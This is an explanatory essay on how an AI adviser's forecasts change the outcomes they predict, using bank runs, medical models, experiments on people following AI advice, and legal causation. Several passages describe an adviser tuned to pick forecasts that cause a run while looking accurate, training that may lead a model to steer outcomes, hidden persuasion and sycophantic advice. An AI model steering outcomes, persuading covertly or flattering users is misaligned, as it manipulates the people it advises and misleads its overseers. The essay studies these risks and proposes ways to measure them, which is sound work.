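# When an AI's forecast changes the outcome: separating what an AI adviser predicts from what it brings about

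## How can a forecast bring about what it forecasts?

A forecast about people can change what happens, because people read it and act on it. If depositors hear that a bank may fail, they may withdraw their money, which can cause the failure. Drivers who hear that a road is clear can fill it with cars. Forecasts of natural events mostly don't have this effect; predicting an eclipse doesn't change when it occurs. Economists and sociologists have argued about this feedback since the 1920s. It now matters for AI too, because even an AI that only answers questions changes events whenever somebody acts on an answer.

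An *AI adviser* is an AI system that affects the world only through the people or programs that read its answers. When harm follows an answer, did the AI cause the harm or only forecast it? Law and moral philosophy already have two tests for human advisers. The first is whether a person's free choice came between the words and the result, and the second is whether the speaker intended the result or merely foresaw it. Before we can apply either test to an AI, we need to understand how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

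### One bank and two correct answers

Suppose the depositors of a bank ask an AI adviser how likely a run is in the coming month. In a run, so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. If the AI gives no answer, the chance of a run is 0.3. If it announces a probability p, the depositors read it, some of them take fright, and the chance becomes

r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

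The 0.5 stands for how strongly readers react. (An announcement of zero has the same effect here as silence. A real one might calm people, which the formula ignores.)

A forecast of 0.3 is correct as long as nobody reads it. Once the depositors have read it, the chance rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Announcing 0.45 instead would still be wrong, because the chance would rise again.

| The AI announces | Chance of a run once depositors have read it |
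|---|---|
| nothing | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |

Each correction halves the forecast's remaining distance from 0.6. Only a forecast of 0.6 needs no further correction, because 0.6 is the only solution to p = 0.3 + 0.5p.

A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the chance of the event it describes. For this bank, every announcement above zero is performative. A *no-answer forecast*, often called counterfactual, describes what would happen if nobody received the answer. For this bank, it is 0.3. A *self-consistent forecast* is still correct after people have read it and reacted. For this bank, it is 0.6. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

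The no-answer forecast can be quite wrong once people read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a small simulation in which an AI predicts company profits and investors respond. Each company makes 70% of the profit it would have made anyway plus 60% of whatever the AI predicted. If a company would have made 6 and the AI publishes a prediction of 6, the company makes 7.8. The AI learned to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly, but its error on the profits companies made after publication never went away. By the same arithmetic, the self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5.

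Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues against the no-answer forecast because it assumes that the reader hasn't seen an answer, when she knows that she has. This seems right for a depositor deciding whether to withdraw. The argument is weaker for a bank examiner who wants to know how fragile the bank is in itself. Anyone who wants to know the announcement's effect needs both forecasts, since the effect is the difference between them, 0.6 minus 0.3.

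### Learning a number and setting it

That subtraction works only because r(p) describes what happens when the announcement changes and everything else about the bank stays the same. Records of past announcements don't show this directly.

Suppose the 0.3 is an average over equal numbers of two kinds of bank. Without a forecast, a sound bank has a 0.2 chance of a run and a weak one has a 0.4 chance. Depositors can't tell them apart, but the AI has seen the accounts, and it announces the self-consistent figure for each kind, which is 0.4 for the sound banks and 0.8 for the weak ones. A researcher who later checks the records will find runs at 40% of the banks with the lower forecast and 80% of those with the higher one. Weak banks were already more likely to have a run without a forecast, so the researcher would be wrong to attribute the whole 40-point difference to the higher forecast.

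Announcing 0.8 instead of 0.4 adds 20 percentage points to the share of banks that have runs. If someone fixed the announcement at 0.8 for every bank, sound or weak, 70% would have runs; at 0.4, 50% would. The other 20 points in the records come from the banks' own condition, because the AI announced 0.8 for banks whose accounts were already bad.

Researchers in causal inference have a notation for this. P(run | answer = 0.8) is the chance of a run given that we *learn* the answer was 0.8, and here it equals 0.8. P(run | do(answer = 0.8)) is the chance of a run if someone *sets* the answer to 0.8 from outside, whatever the AI would otherwise have announced, and here it equals 0.7. The two differ because learning the AI's answer also gives us information about the bank, while setting the answer only affects readers. A forecast is performative if the second probability changes with the answer,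 however strongly forecasts and outcomes are correlated in the records.

Heitzig points out that conditioning on an answer and intervening to set it give the same result if hypothetical answers come from outside and the AI doesn't model whatever produced them. The distinction matters when the AI treats its own report as evidence about the world, or when a court or regulator has only the records.

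### Merton's bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives an old example, a parable about a run on the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932. One Wednesday, days before payday, the bank's president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows. A rumor has spread that the bank is insolvent. Its assets are in good order, but no bank can pay all its depositors at once, and their rush to withdraw makes the rumor true within two days.

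Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy. It begins as a false account of a situation and provokes behavior that makes it true. He held that this happens only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. He also noticed that the error is hard to detect afterwards, as with the bank records, because the prophet can point to what happened as proof of having been right all along. His main example was of white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions as supposed strikebreakers. Those workers had few other jobs open to them, so they took the strikebreaking jobs.

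Merton's idea is narrower than performativity because it covers only statements that start out false and become true. The announcement of 0.3 in the worked example is instead true until somebody reads it. Merton described this opposite pattern in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so that the predicted event doesn't happen. It is now usually called self-defeating or self-negating. Traffic forecasts are the standard example. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a service that predicts light traffic on a route, after which drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

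Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on how readers respond to each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sorts people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a panic are trackers, and drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. A forecast of a run on the same bank could be either self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If a deposit insurer also read the forecast and sent in cash when the forecast chance of a run, p, was high, the actual chance might be 0.6 − 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast would then be 0.4, lower than the 0.6 chance of a run without a forecast.

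Self-defeating forecasts are often the useful ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask a question-answering AI about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A warning that prevents a bank run looks like a mistake in the records, so accuracy after the fact is a poor measure of a forecast's usefulness.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

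Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that reliable economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarize his reasoning, any forecast with enough authority and reach sets off economic activity that changes the outcome and makes the forecast invalid. If the forecaster allows for this reaction and publishes a new number, that number sets off another reaction. Karl Popper took up the theme in 1957 under the name "Oedipus effect", after the myth in which an oracle's prophecy helps to bring about the events that fulfill it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Popper's phrase among several later names for what Merton had described.

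By then a mathematical reply existed. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) separated private predictions, which change nothing because nobody outside hears them, from public ones. They concluded that a public prediction can change events and still come true. Such a prediction exists whenever the outcome depends *continuously* on the prediction, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon published much the same argument that year for election forecasts, where voters may rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog.

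The argument fits on a graph with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The readers' reaction is a line from the left edge to the right. It starts on or above the diagonal because no probability is below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because none is above 1. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct after publication. In the bank example, the line starts at 0.3, ends at 0.8 and crosses the diagonal at 0.6. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts with many numbers in them.

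This refutes the claim that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle, but it gives a forecaster little practical help. Palacio-Vera objects that finding the crossing point requires knowing the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the depositors trust the AI half as much as it assumes, so that the chance of a run is 0.3 + 0.25p. The self-consistent forecast is then 0.4, and the AI's announcement of 0.6 yields a chance of 0.45. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

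Continuity can also fail. Suppose the deposit insurer steps in only when the announced risk of a run is 0.5 or higher, and that doing so cuts the chance of a run from 0.7 to 0.1. Every announcement is then wrong, because one below 0.5 leaves the chance at 0.7 and one of 0.5 or higher lowers it to 0.1.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gets around both difficulties by letting the forecaster randomize and requiring that forecasts match outcomes on average, across a chosen set of statistical tests. For the insurer's threshold, an AI could announce slightly under 0.5 two-thirds of the time and exactly 0.5 the rest of the time. Runs would then happen in half of all cases, as forecast. Perdomo proves that an efficient method for finding such forecasts always exists, even when the reaction to a forecast jumps and the forecaster doesn't know beforehand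 what the reaction will be. However, the method learns from many repeated cases, so it suits a hospital that scores thousands of patients better than a single bank whose depositors are reading the forecast today.

Perdomo also shows that correct forecasts of this kind can be nearly useless. Suppose that for a set of banks, announcing 0.5 gives each bank a 50% chance of a run that month, while announcing 0 or 1 would also make itself true. An AI that announces 0.5 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone identify which banks will fail. These banks have more than one self-consistent forecast, and a later section covers the problems of choosing among them. The original bank has only one, because its chance of a run moves by only half as much as the announcement, and there is exactly one self-consistent forecast whenever that ratio stays below one.

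### Performative prediction and the oracle

Standard machine learning theory has for decades assumed that a model doesn't affect the data it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and gave the effect its current name, adapting "performativity" from the social sciences. In the paper's opening example, a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The paper describes putting a model into use as a do(·) intervention, in which the developer sets the model and a new distribution of outcomes follows.

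A firm in this position usually retrains its model repeatedly on fresh data, just as the bank forecast went from 0.3 to 0.45 to 0.525. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on one model if the population reacts weakly enough and the measure of error is well behaved. They call that model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it has itself produced. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that it can also settle on a model that performs far worse than the best available one.

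Unlike Merton's bank, the lending example involves many individual predictions, each affecting one person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that predictions in machine learning usually exert influence this way, whereas Morgenstern and Grunberg had in mind one central forecast that everybody hears. An AI adviser can influence outcomes in either way. If ten thousand depositors each ask it in private whether their savings are safe, its answers may cause the bank to fail without anyone publishing a forecast.

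AI safety researchers came to the subject while looking for a design for very capable AI that would be useful without being dangerous. One option was the "oracle", which *Thinking inside the box*, an article from 2012, defined as an AI that doesn't act in the world except by answering questions. Its appeal is that it would control no robots or trading accounts, so people would still make every decision themselves.

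Armstrong and O'Rourke observed that even with every other channel sealed, an oracle still affects the world through its answers. They distinguished questions whose answers describe an outcome from those whose answers come close to determining one, as when a stock rises because the oracle named it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) illustrated the same distinction in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* with a bank run, in which a newspaper's AI is the forecaster and its readers are the depositors. Heitzig adds that influence itself can't be the fault, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers. If that is right, an AI adviser's safety can't depend on its having no effects, and we need to say which effects count against it.

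### Three questions about one run

In the original bank example, the AI announces a forecast of 0.6, the depositors read it, and the run happens. Asking whether the AI caused the run combines three questions that can have different answers.

To tell whether the announcement made a difference, we compare the chance of a run with and without it. The chance would have been 0.3 without the announcement, so the announcement doubled it to 0.6. But this particular run might have happened anyway. If the announcement never prevents a run, half of the runs that follow it would have happened without it, so there is an even chance that this one would have too.

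The value of r(p) doesn't determine whether the AI, or the company that made it, is responsible for that difference. Each depositor read the forecast, thought about it and freely decided to go to the bank. If the readers had instead been trading programs that sold automatically at any forecast above 0.5, the arithmetic could have been the same, but no human decision would have come between the forecast and the harm. Many people, rightly or wrongly, would judge the two cases differently.

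A forecast's effect on the outcome may or may not be intended. Suppose two advisers both announce a 0.6 probability of a bank run. One got the figure by solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p. The other's operator had bet against the bank's shares and tuned the system to pick whichever number made a run most likely while still looking accurate afterwards, which for this bank is also 0.6. Depositors see the same figure and the bank faces the same risk, so the two cases differ only in how the answer was selected. Training for accuracy might itself favor answers that make events easier to predict, which would give the system a kind of aim its makers didn't intend. Intent is especially hard to judge when forecasts are self-consistent, because an AI has to account for its own effect on depositors to arrive at 0.6, even if nothing in its design favors a run.

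## How much do AI forecasts and advice change what people do?

The bank example assumed that depositors react strongly to a forecast. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much people change their behavior in response to AI forecasts and advice. They also give some evidence about whether people's decisions were free and informed, which matters because such decisions can break the legal link between advice and harm.

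### Two boxes and a supposed prediction

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people choose differently just because they believe an AI has predicted their choice. They ran four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about prediction and choice.

A participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant doesn't know the prediction, but knows it has already determined what is in Box B. Taking both boxes therefore always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may treat taking only Box B as evidence that it contains the $3.

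In the first study, 41% of participants gave up a guaranteed dollar by taking only Box B when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

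Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. That figure probably overstates the AI's effect, because some people also gave up the guaranteed dollar when a random device filled the box. Subtracting them leaves 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second. Naito and Shirado also report that people earned 10.7% to 42.9% less than they would have if everyone had taken both boxes. Both percentages describe the same average loss of 43 cents per person, which is 42.9% of the $1 that both boxes hold when Box B is empty and 10.7% of the $4 they hold when it is full.

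The researchers told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy. On average, people guessed that its prediction would match their choice about 62% of the time. If the AI is right with probability p, someone who treats their own choice as evidence of its prediction will find that taking only Box B looks better when 3p is greater than 1 + 3(1 − p). This requires p to be above two-thirds, so 62% is too low. People who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, so belief in its accuracy can't fully explain their choices.

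Predictions from human experts also have this effect. In a third study, 303 people read three stories with the same structure as the box game. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire the participant, based on a prediction of whether they will interview elsewhere. People made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction.

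The fourth study had 201 people play five rounds, with feedback after each. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted. The increase came from the group for whom it always predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so people who took it alone got nothing, and many learned to take the dollar. This explanation is simpler than Naito and Shirado's comparison to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the last round, 30.6% of this group still took only Box B, twice the share with the random generator, although the people given the random generator had played only once.

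Participants had passed a test of the rules, and nobody pressed them to leave the dollar behind. But the researchers had misled them into believing that the AI was predicting their choices, when it made no real predictions in any of the studies. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the game. One expected the AI to predict the safe choice and took only Box B to do the opposite, although under the rules that prediction would have left Box B empty. An AI with a real record of accuracy might affect people more.

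### Forecasts that look accurate because doctors act on them

Doctors can use a forecast to decide whom to treat, and those decisions can then make the forecast look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only patients with a good forecast. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit from it.

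Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
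| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. When there are only two possible forecasts, it is the average of the share of survivors who had the good forecast and the share of deaths that had the bad one. Before the change, both shares are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterward, because 20 more patients have died, the shares are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

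Checking the probabilities against actual survival would catch this, because the model forecast 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% of those patients survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new records, it would correctly forecast 20%, which is self-consistent in the same sense as the forecast in the bank example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for choosing treatments.

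A model that helps patients can look less accurate in the records, just as a warning that prevents a bank run can look wrong afterwards. If preventive drugs work for patients with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients. The model's AUC, which measures how well it separates patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, then falls.

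Van Amsterdam and colleagues used proofs and simulations, not patient data. They assumed that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and that the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. So they showed that the problem can arise with ordinary treatment effects, but not how often it does. They recommend randomly choosing which caregivers see a model's forecasts and comparing their patients' outcomes.

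*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with less than a 10% forecast chance of survival, it may never find out that better technology could now save some of them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also covers forecasts that change only how an outcome comes about. For example, a pessimistic forecast might lead doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. Someone reading the records can't easily tell this patient from one whom treatment would have saved. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that an AI learning from such records could give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, though it would then have less data to learn from.

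The doctors in the radiotherapy example decide for themselves, but they know which patients are likely to live longest when they need to know which would benefit from treatment. The patients bear the harm without making any choice that could count as accepting it.

### Following answers that are wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people follow an AI's wrong answers. They gave 359 people in a laboratory seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others. Those with access opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did so and the chatbot was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

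Some of those four-fifths might have made the same mistake without the AI. Participants without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, and many of them presumably fell for the same obvious answers. Participants with a chatbot got 31.5% right when it was wrong, so the bad advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. If it affected only the puzzles for which people opened the chat, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points. When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%.

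People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. In two further experiments, which brought the total to 1,372 people, neither a time limit nor payment and feedback for each answer eliminated the effect of bad advice.

Interface design may not help people much in telling good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, and people overrode the wrong advice 43.8% of the time with one interface and 35.4% with another. With the second interface, they also rejected less of the correct advice. The design changed how often people agreed with the AI but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

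*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but false information from the AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. If this holds more widely, a disclaimer is weak evidence that a user made an informed choice, because the user may know that AI makes mistakes but be unable to recognize a particular one.

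Puzzles have checkable answers, and little depends on them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at more personal decisions. Most of the 2,302 UK participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who did reported having followed its advice. The share was still above 60% for advice that an automated grader had rated as high-stakes.

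A control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies, and 59.5% of them also reported following its advice. The difference between the groups is 16 points, and they had received different kinds of advice. The study relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. It didn't test bad advice, because the researchers filtered out the few harmful messages before anyone saw them.

This experiment comes closer than the others to an informed choice. Participants picked the topic, knew the advice came from an AI and were told to treat it with caution. They then had weeks to think it over or ask someone else. Most still reported following the advice, but their long-term well-being was no better than that of the people who had chatted about hobbies.

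### Persuasion in a survey and in ordinary use

Earlier experiments found that chatbots can change political opinions, but in nearly all of them researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

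For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The first shift corresponds to a change of about 1 percentage point (too small to distinguish from zero) in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the second to a change of about 21 points.

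Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because it was rare. Four in ten people in that group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics in everyone's app. But adjusting for the people who never saw the arguments raises the estimate only to 0.068. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open persuasion group.

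The timing of the final survey favored the open conversation, because the researchers asked for opinions right after it but weeks after some of the hidden arguments. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke well of it. The effect on their opinions was 0.168 standard deviations at first, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The larger effect came where people could see what the chatbot was doing. People in the open conversation rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who chatted about an unrelated topic did. Hidden persuasion mostly escaped notice, with ratings that differed from those for an ordinary chatbot by only 0.13 standard deviations. A strong influence can therefore still leave someone with a fairly informed choice, and a court that looked only at the size of the effect would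 miss whether people had noticed the persuasion. The study measured opinions and hypothetical votes, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted differently.

### Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophantic AI tells users what they want to hear. A Stanford University team led by the computer scientist Myra Cheng compared personal advice from AI models with advice from people. Eleven leading models endorsed users' behavior 49% more often than humans did, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026).

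*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a live-chat experiment. Sycophantic answers raised people's ratings of how much they were in the right by 1.06 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51 points. People still rated these answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured ratings and intentions, so we don't know how many people went on to apologize.

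*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which 1,400 US adults talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The trial found that the sycophantic AI also affected how people felt about dealing with each other, which they found harder and less satisfying.

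It is hard to say whether someone who acts on sycophantic advice has made an informed choice. They arrive with an opinion and leave more convinced of it, so the decision looks like their own. But they have missed an objection that a friend might have raised, and because they like the answer, they have little reason to seek other views. Developers can reduce sycophancy to some extent. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical by telling it to begin its answers with "wait a minute".

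### High-stakes decisions and deployed models

Laboratory experiments that use puzzles or a few dollars can't show how people respond to AI advice when their life or savings depend on it. Someone deciding about surgery might consult a second doctor, which would weaken the AI's influence, or might be frightened and short of time and rely on it more. Luettgau and colleagues note that deliberately varying the stakes of personal advice would be ethically difficult, so they could only compare people whose problems already differed in their stakes.

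They also studied a single structured conversation and deliberately avoided the intensive use and personal crises that have led to the most serious concerns, including lawsuits over chatbots. A trial of 2,302 people could also miss rare reactions. If one user in 5,000 reacted disastrously to some kind of advice, the trial would probably not include any of them.

None of these studies measured whether a deployed model steers outcomes to make its forecasts come true. Naito and Shirado fixed their AI's predictions in advance, and the chatbot in the experiment on basic income argued because it was instructed to. In the radiotherapy example, the harm comes from how doctors use the hospital model's forecasts, not from any aim the model has of keeping patients from treatment.

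Measuring such steering would take two comparisons. In the bank example, researchers could publish an AI's forecasts for a randomly chosen group of banks and withhold them for the rest, to measure how much the forecasts change the number of runs. They would also need to compare two versions of the AI, one trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts and the other only on the accuracy of forecasts nobody saw. If both versions could predict depositors' reactions equally well, but the first more often chose forecasts that made runs easier to predict, that would be evidence of steering.

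## When does a person's own choice break the link between advice and harm?

Courts usually take two steps to decide whether somebody caused a harm. They first ask whether the harm would have happened without that person's conduct. If not, the conduct is a *but-for cause*. They then ask whether the conduct is connected closely enough to the harm to make the person responsible. If it is, the conduct is also a *legal cause*, known in US law as a proximate cause.

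Without the second step, responsibility would have no end. *Causation in the Law*, legal scholar Tony Honoré's 2005 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The patient has a child, who grows up and murders someone. The murder wouldn't have happened without the doctor's mistake, but we don't hold the doctor responsible for it.

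For the bank run, arithmetic settles much of the first step. The second is harder, because each depositor decided for herself whether to withdraw.

### How many runs did the announcement cause?

In the bank example, an announcement of p raises the chance of a run from 0.3 to r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. If the announcement never prevents a run, the share of runs that wouldn't have happened without it is

(r(p) − 0.3) / r(p).

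| The AI announces | Chance of a run | Share of runs due to the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.625 |

In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that a but-for cause is more likely than not (above 50%). An announcement of 0.6 just fails this test, because exactly half of the runs that follow it would have happened anyway. An announcement of 1.0 passes. An announcement passes only if it more than doubles the chance of a run.

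If an AI always announces the self-consistent forecast, the announcement's share of the chance of a run depends on how strongly depositors react, not on how fragile the bank was. The forecast p equals the chance of a run, and the announcement contributes 0.5p of that chance, so its share is 0.5p divided by p, or one half. If depositors reacted a little more strongly, at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the share would be 0.6 and every run would pass the test.

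The figure of one half also assumes that the announcement never prevents a run. If it prevents some, one half is the minimum share of runs due to the announcement. Suppose the forecast also alerts a deposit insurer, which saves some banks that would otherwise have failed. If the announcement prevents runs at 10 banks in 100 and causes them at 40, the total still rises from 30 to 60, but 40 of the 60 runs, or two-thirds, are due to the announcement. For the same rise in runs, an AI whose warnings save some banks is therefore more likely to be a but-for cause of the runs that remain.

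These are averages, and a court would usually have other evidence, such as messages in which depositors explained why they withdrew, but sometimes it has none. *Causation in the Law*, a later version of Honoré's encyclopedia entry, describes two hunters who both fire when only one shot hits the victim. If nothing shows whose shot it was, each hunter can say there is only a 50% probability that it was his. In the 1948 case behind the example, California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his.

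If two AI advisers announce 0.9 on the same morning, and either announcement alone would have set off the run, each company can truthfully say that the run would have happened without its own AI. Many legal scholars therefore prefer a broader test, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the outcome. Each announcement forms such a set with the crowd of nervous depositors, so both count as causes.

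Advice is also often only one of several reasons for a choice. A depositor may have heard a rumor and seen a queue before she read the forecast, and she may not know whether she would have left her money in the bank without the forecast. Honoré points out that sometimes we know only that a person's reasons together were enough to persuade her. A strict but-for test would exclude much influential advice as a cause at the first step.

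### The free, deliberate and informed act

Honoré and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart developed the best-known account of the second step in a 1959 book, revised in 1985. Judges often say they decide questions of legal cause by common sense. Hart and Honoré thought those judges might be using the same principles as ordinary people outside court. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, calls the two main principles abnormality and choice.

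Abnormality explains why we say that a short circuit caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, we might well call the oxygen a cause. *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (Dray, 1986) illustrates the role of choice with a man who knows that a hurricane is coming and weakens the supports of his neighbor's roof. We trace the collapse back past the wind to the man and usually stop there.

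Hart and Honoré's rule for later human acts follows from this. If a second person's act is free, deliberate, informed and meant to exploit the situation the first person created, we normally trace the harm back to her and no further. Lawyers call her act an *intervening act*, or *novus actus interveniens*.

Hart and Honoré explain why we stop tracing harm back when we reach a person's choice, but not when we reach a gust of wind. *Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward, 2014) quotes their explanation at length. They start from the simplest kind of responsibility, where we say "he broke it". Starting a fire that spreads through dry grass is similar, because only normal conditions come between the act and the damage. Once another person's choice is also necessary, the damage no longer looks like an extension of what the first person did. Honoré later added a reason about identity. If we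 never stopped tracing, a student's exam result would belong equally to her parents, teachers and doctor, and nothing would be distinctively hers.

An act may not be free, deliberate and informed because the person is a child, or can't control her body or understand what she is doing. Someone may have deceived or threatened her. She may have had a duty to act, or only one real choice in a difficult situation. Dray objects that these exceptions depend on value judgments. We excuse someone who gives in when threatened with a gun but not someone who gives in to a frown, and we can't explain the difference without deciding which interests are worth protecting.

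This rule is hard to apply to the depositors. Each wanted only to save her own money, not to bring the bank down. Hart and Honoré's wording requires an intention to exploit the situation, so the withdrawals may not break the link. Many depositors also had little real choice. Once others had read the forecast and started to withdraw, leaving money in the bank was dangerous, even for someone who thought the forecast was foolish.

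The rule is easier to apply when no person comes between the answer and the harm. Trading programs that sell automatically whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 resemble a spring gun, which fires when somebody trips a wire. Whoever sets a spring gun is directly responsible for a death it causes, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. The AI adviser is also a mechanism, so a company couldn't easily argue that its system's answer was the free act that broke the link.

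Hart and Honoré had a separate category for influence on other people, including advice, which covers giving them reasons and giving them opportunities. Someone who persuades another person to act doesn't cause the act in the way that a spark causes a fire, but can still be responsible for having persuaded them. An adviser who recommends a withdrawal gives a depositor a reason to act, while a burglar who leaves a door open gives a later thief an opportunity. The later encyclopedia entry suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. So even if a depositor's choice breaks the ordinary causal link, the adviser may still be liable for having given the depositor a reason to withdraw, depending partly on what an adviser owes the person it advises.

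### A syringe and a hostage

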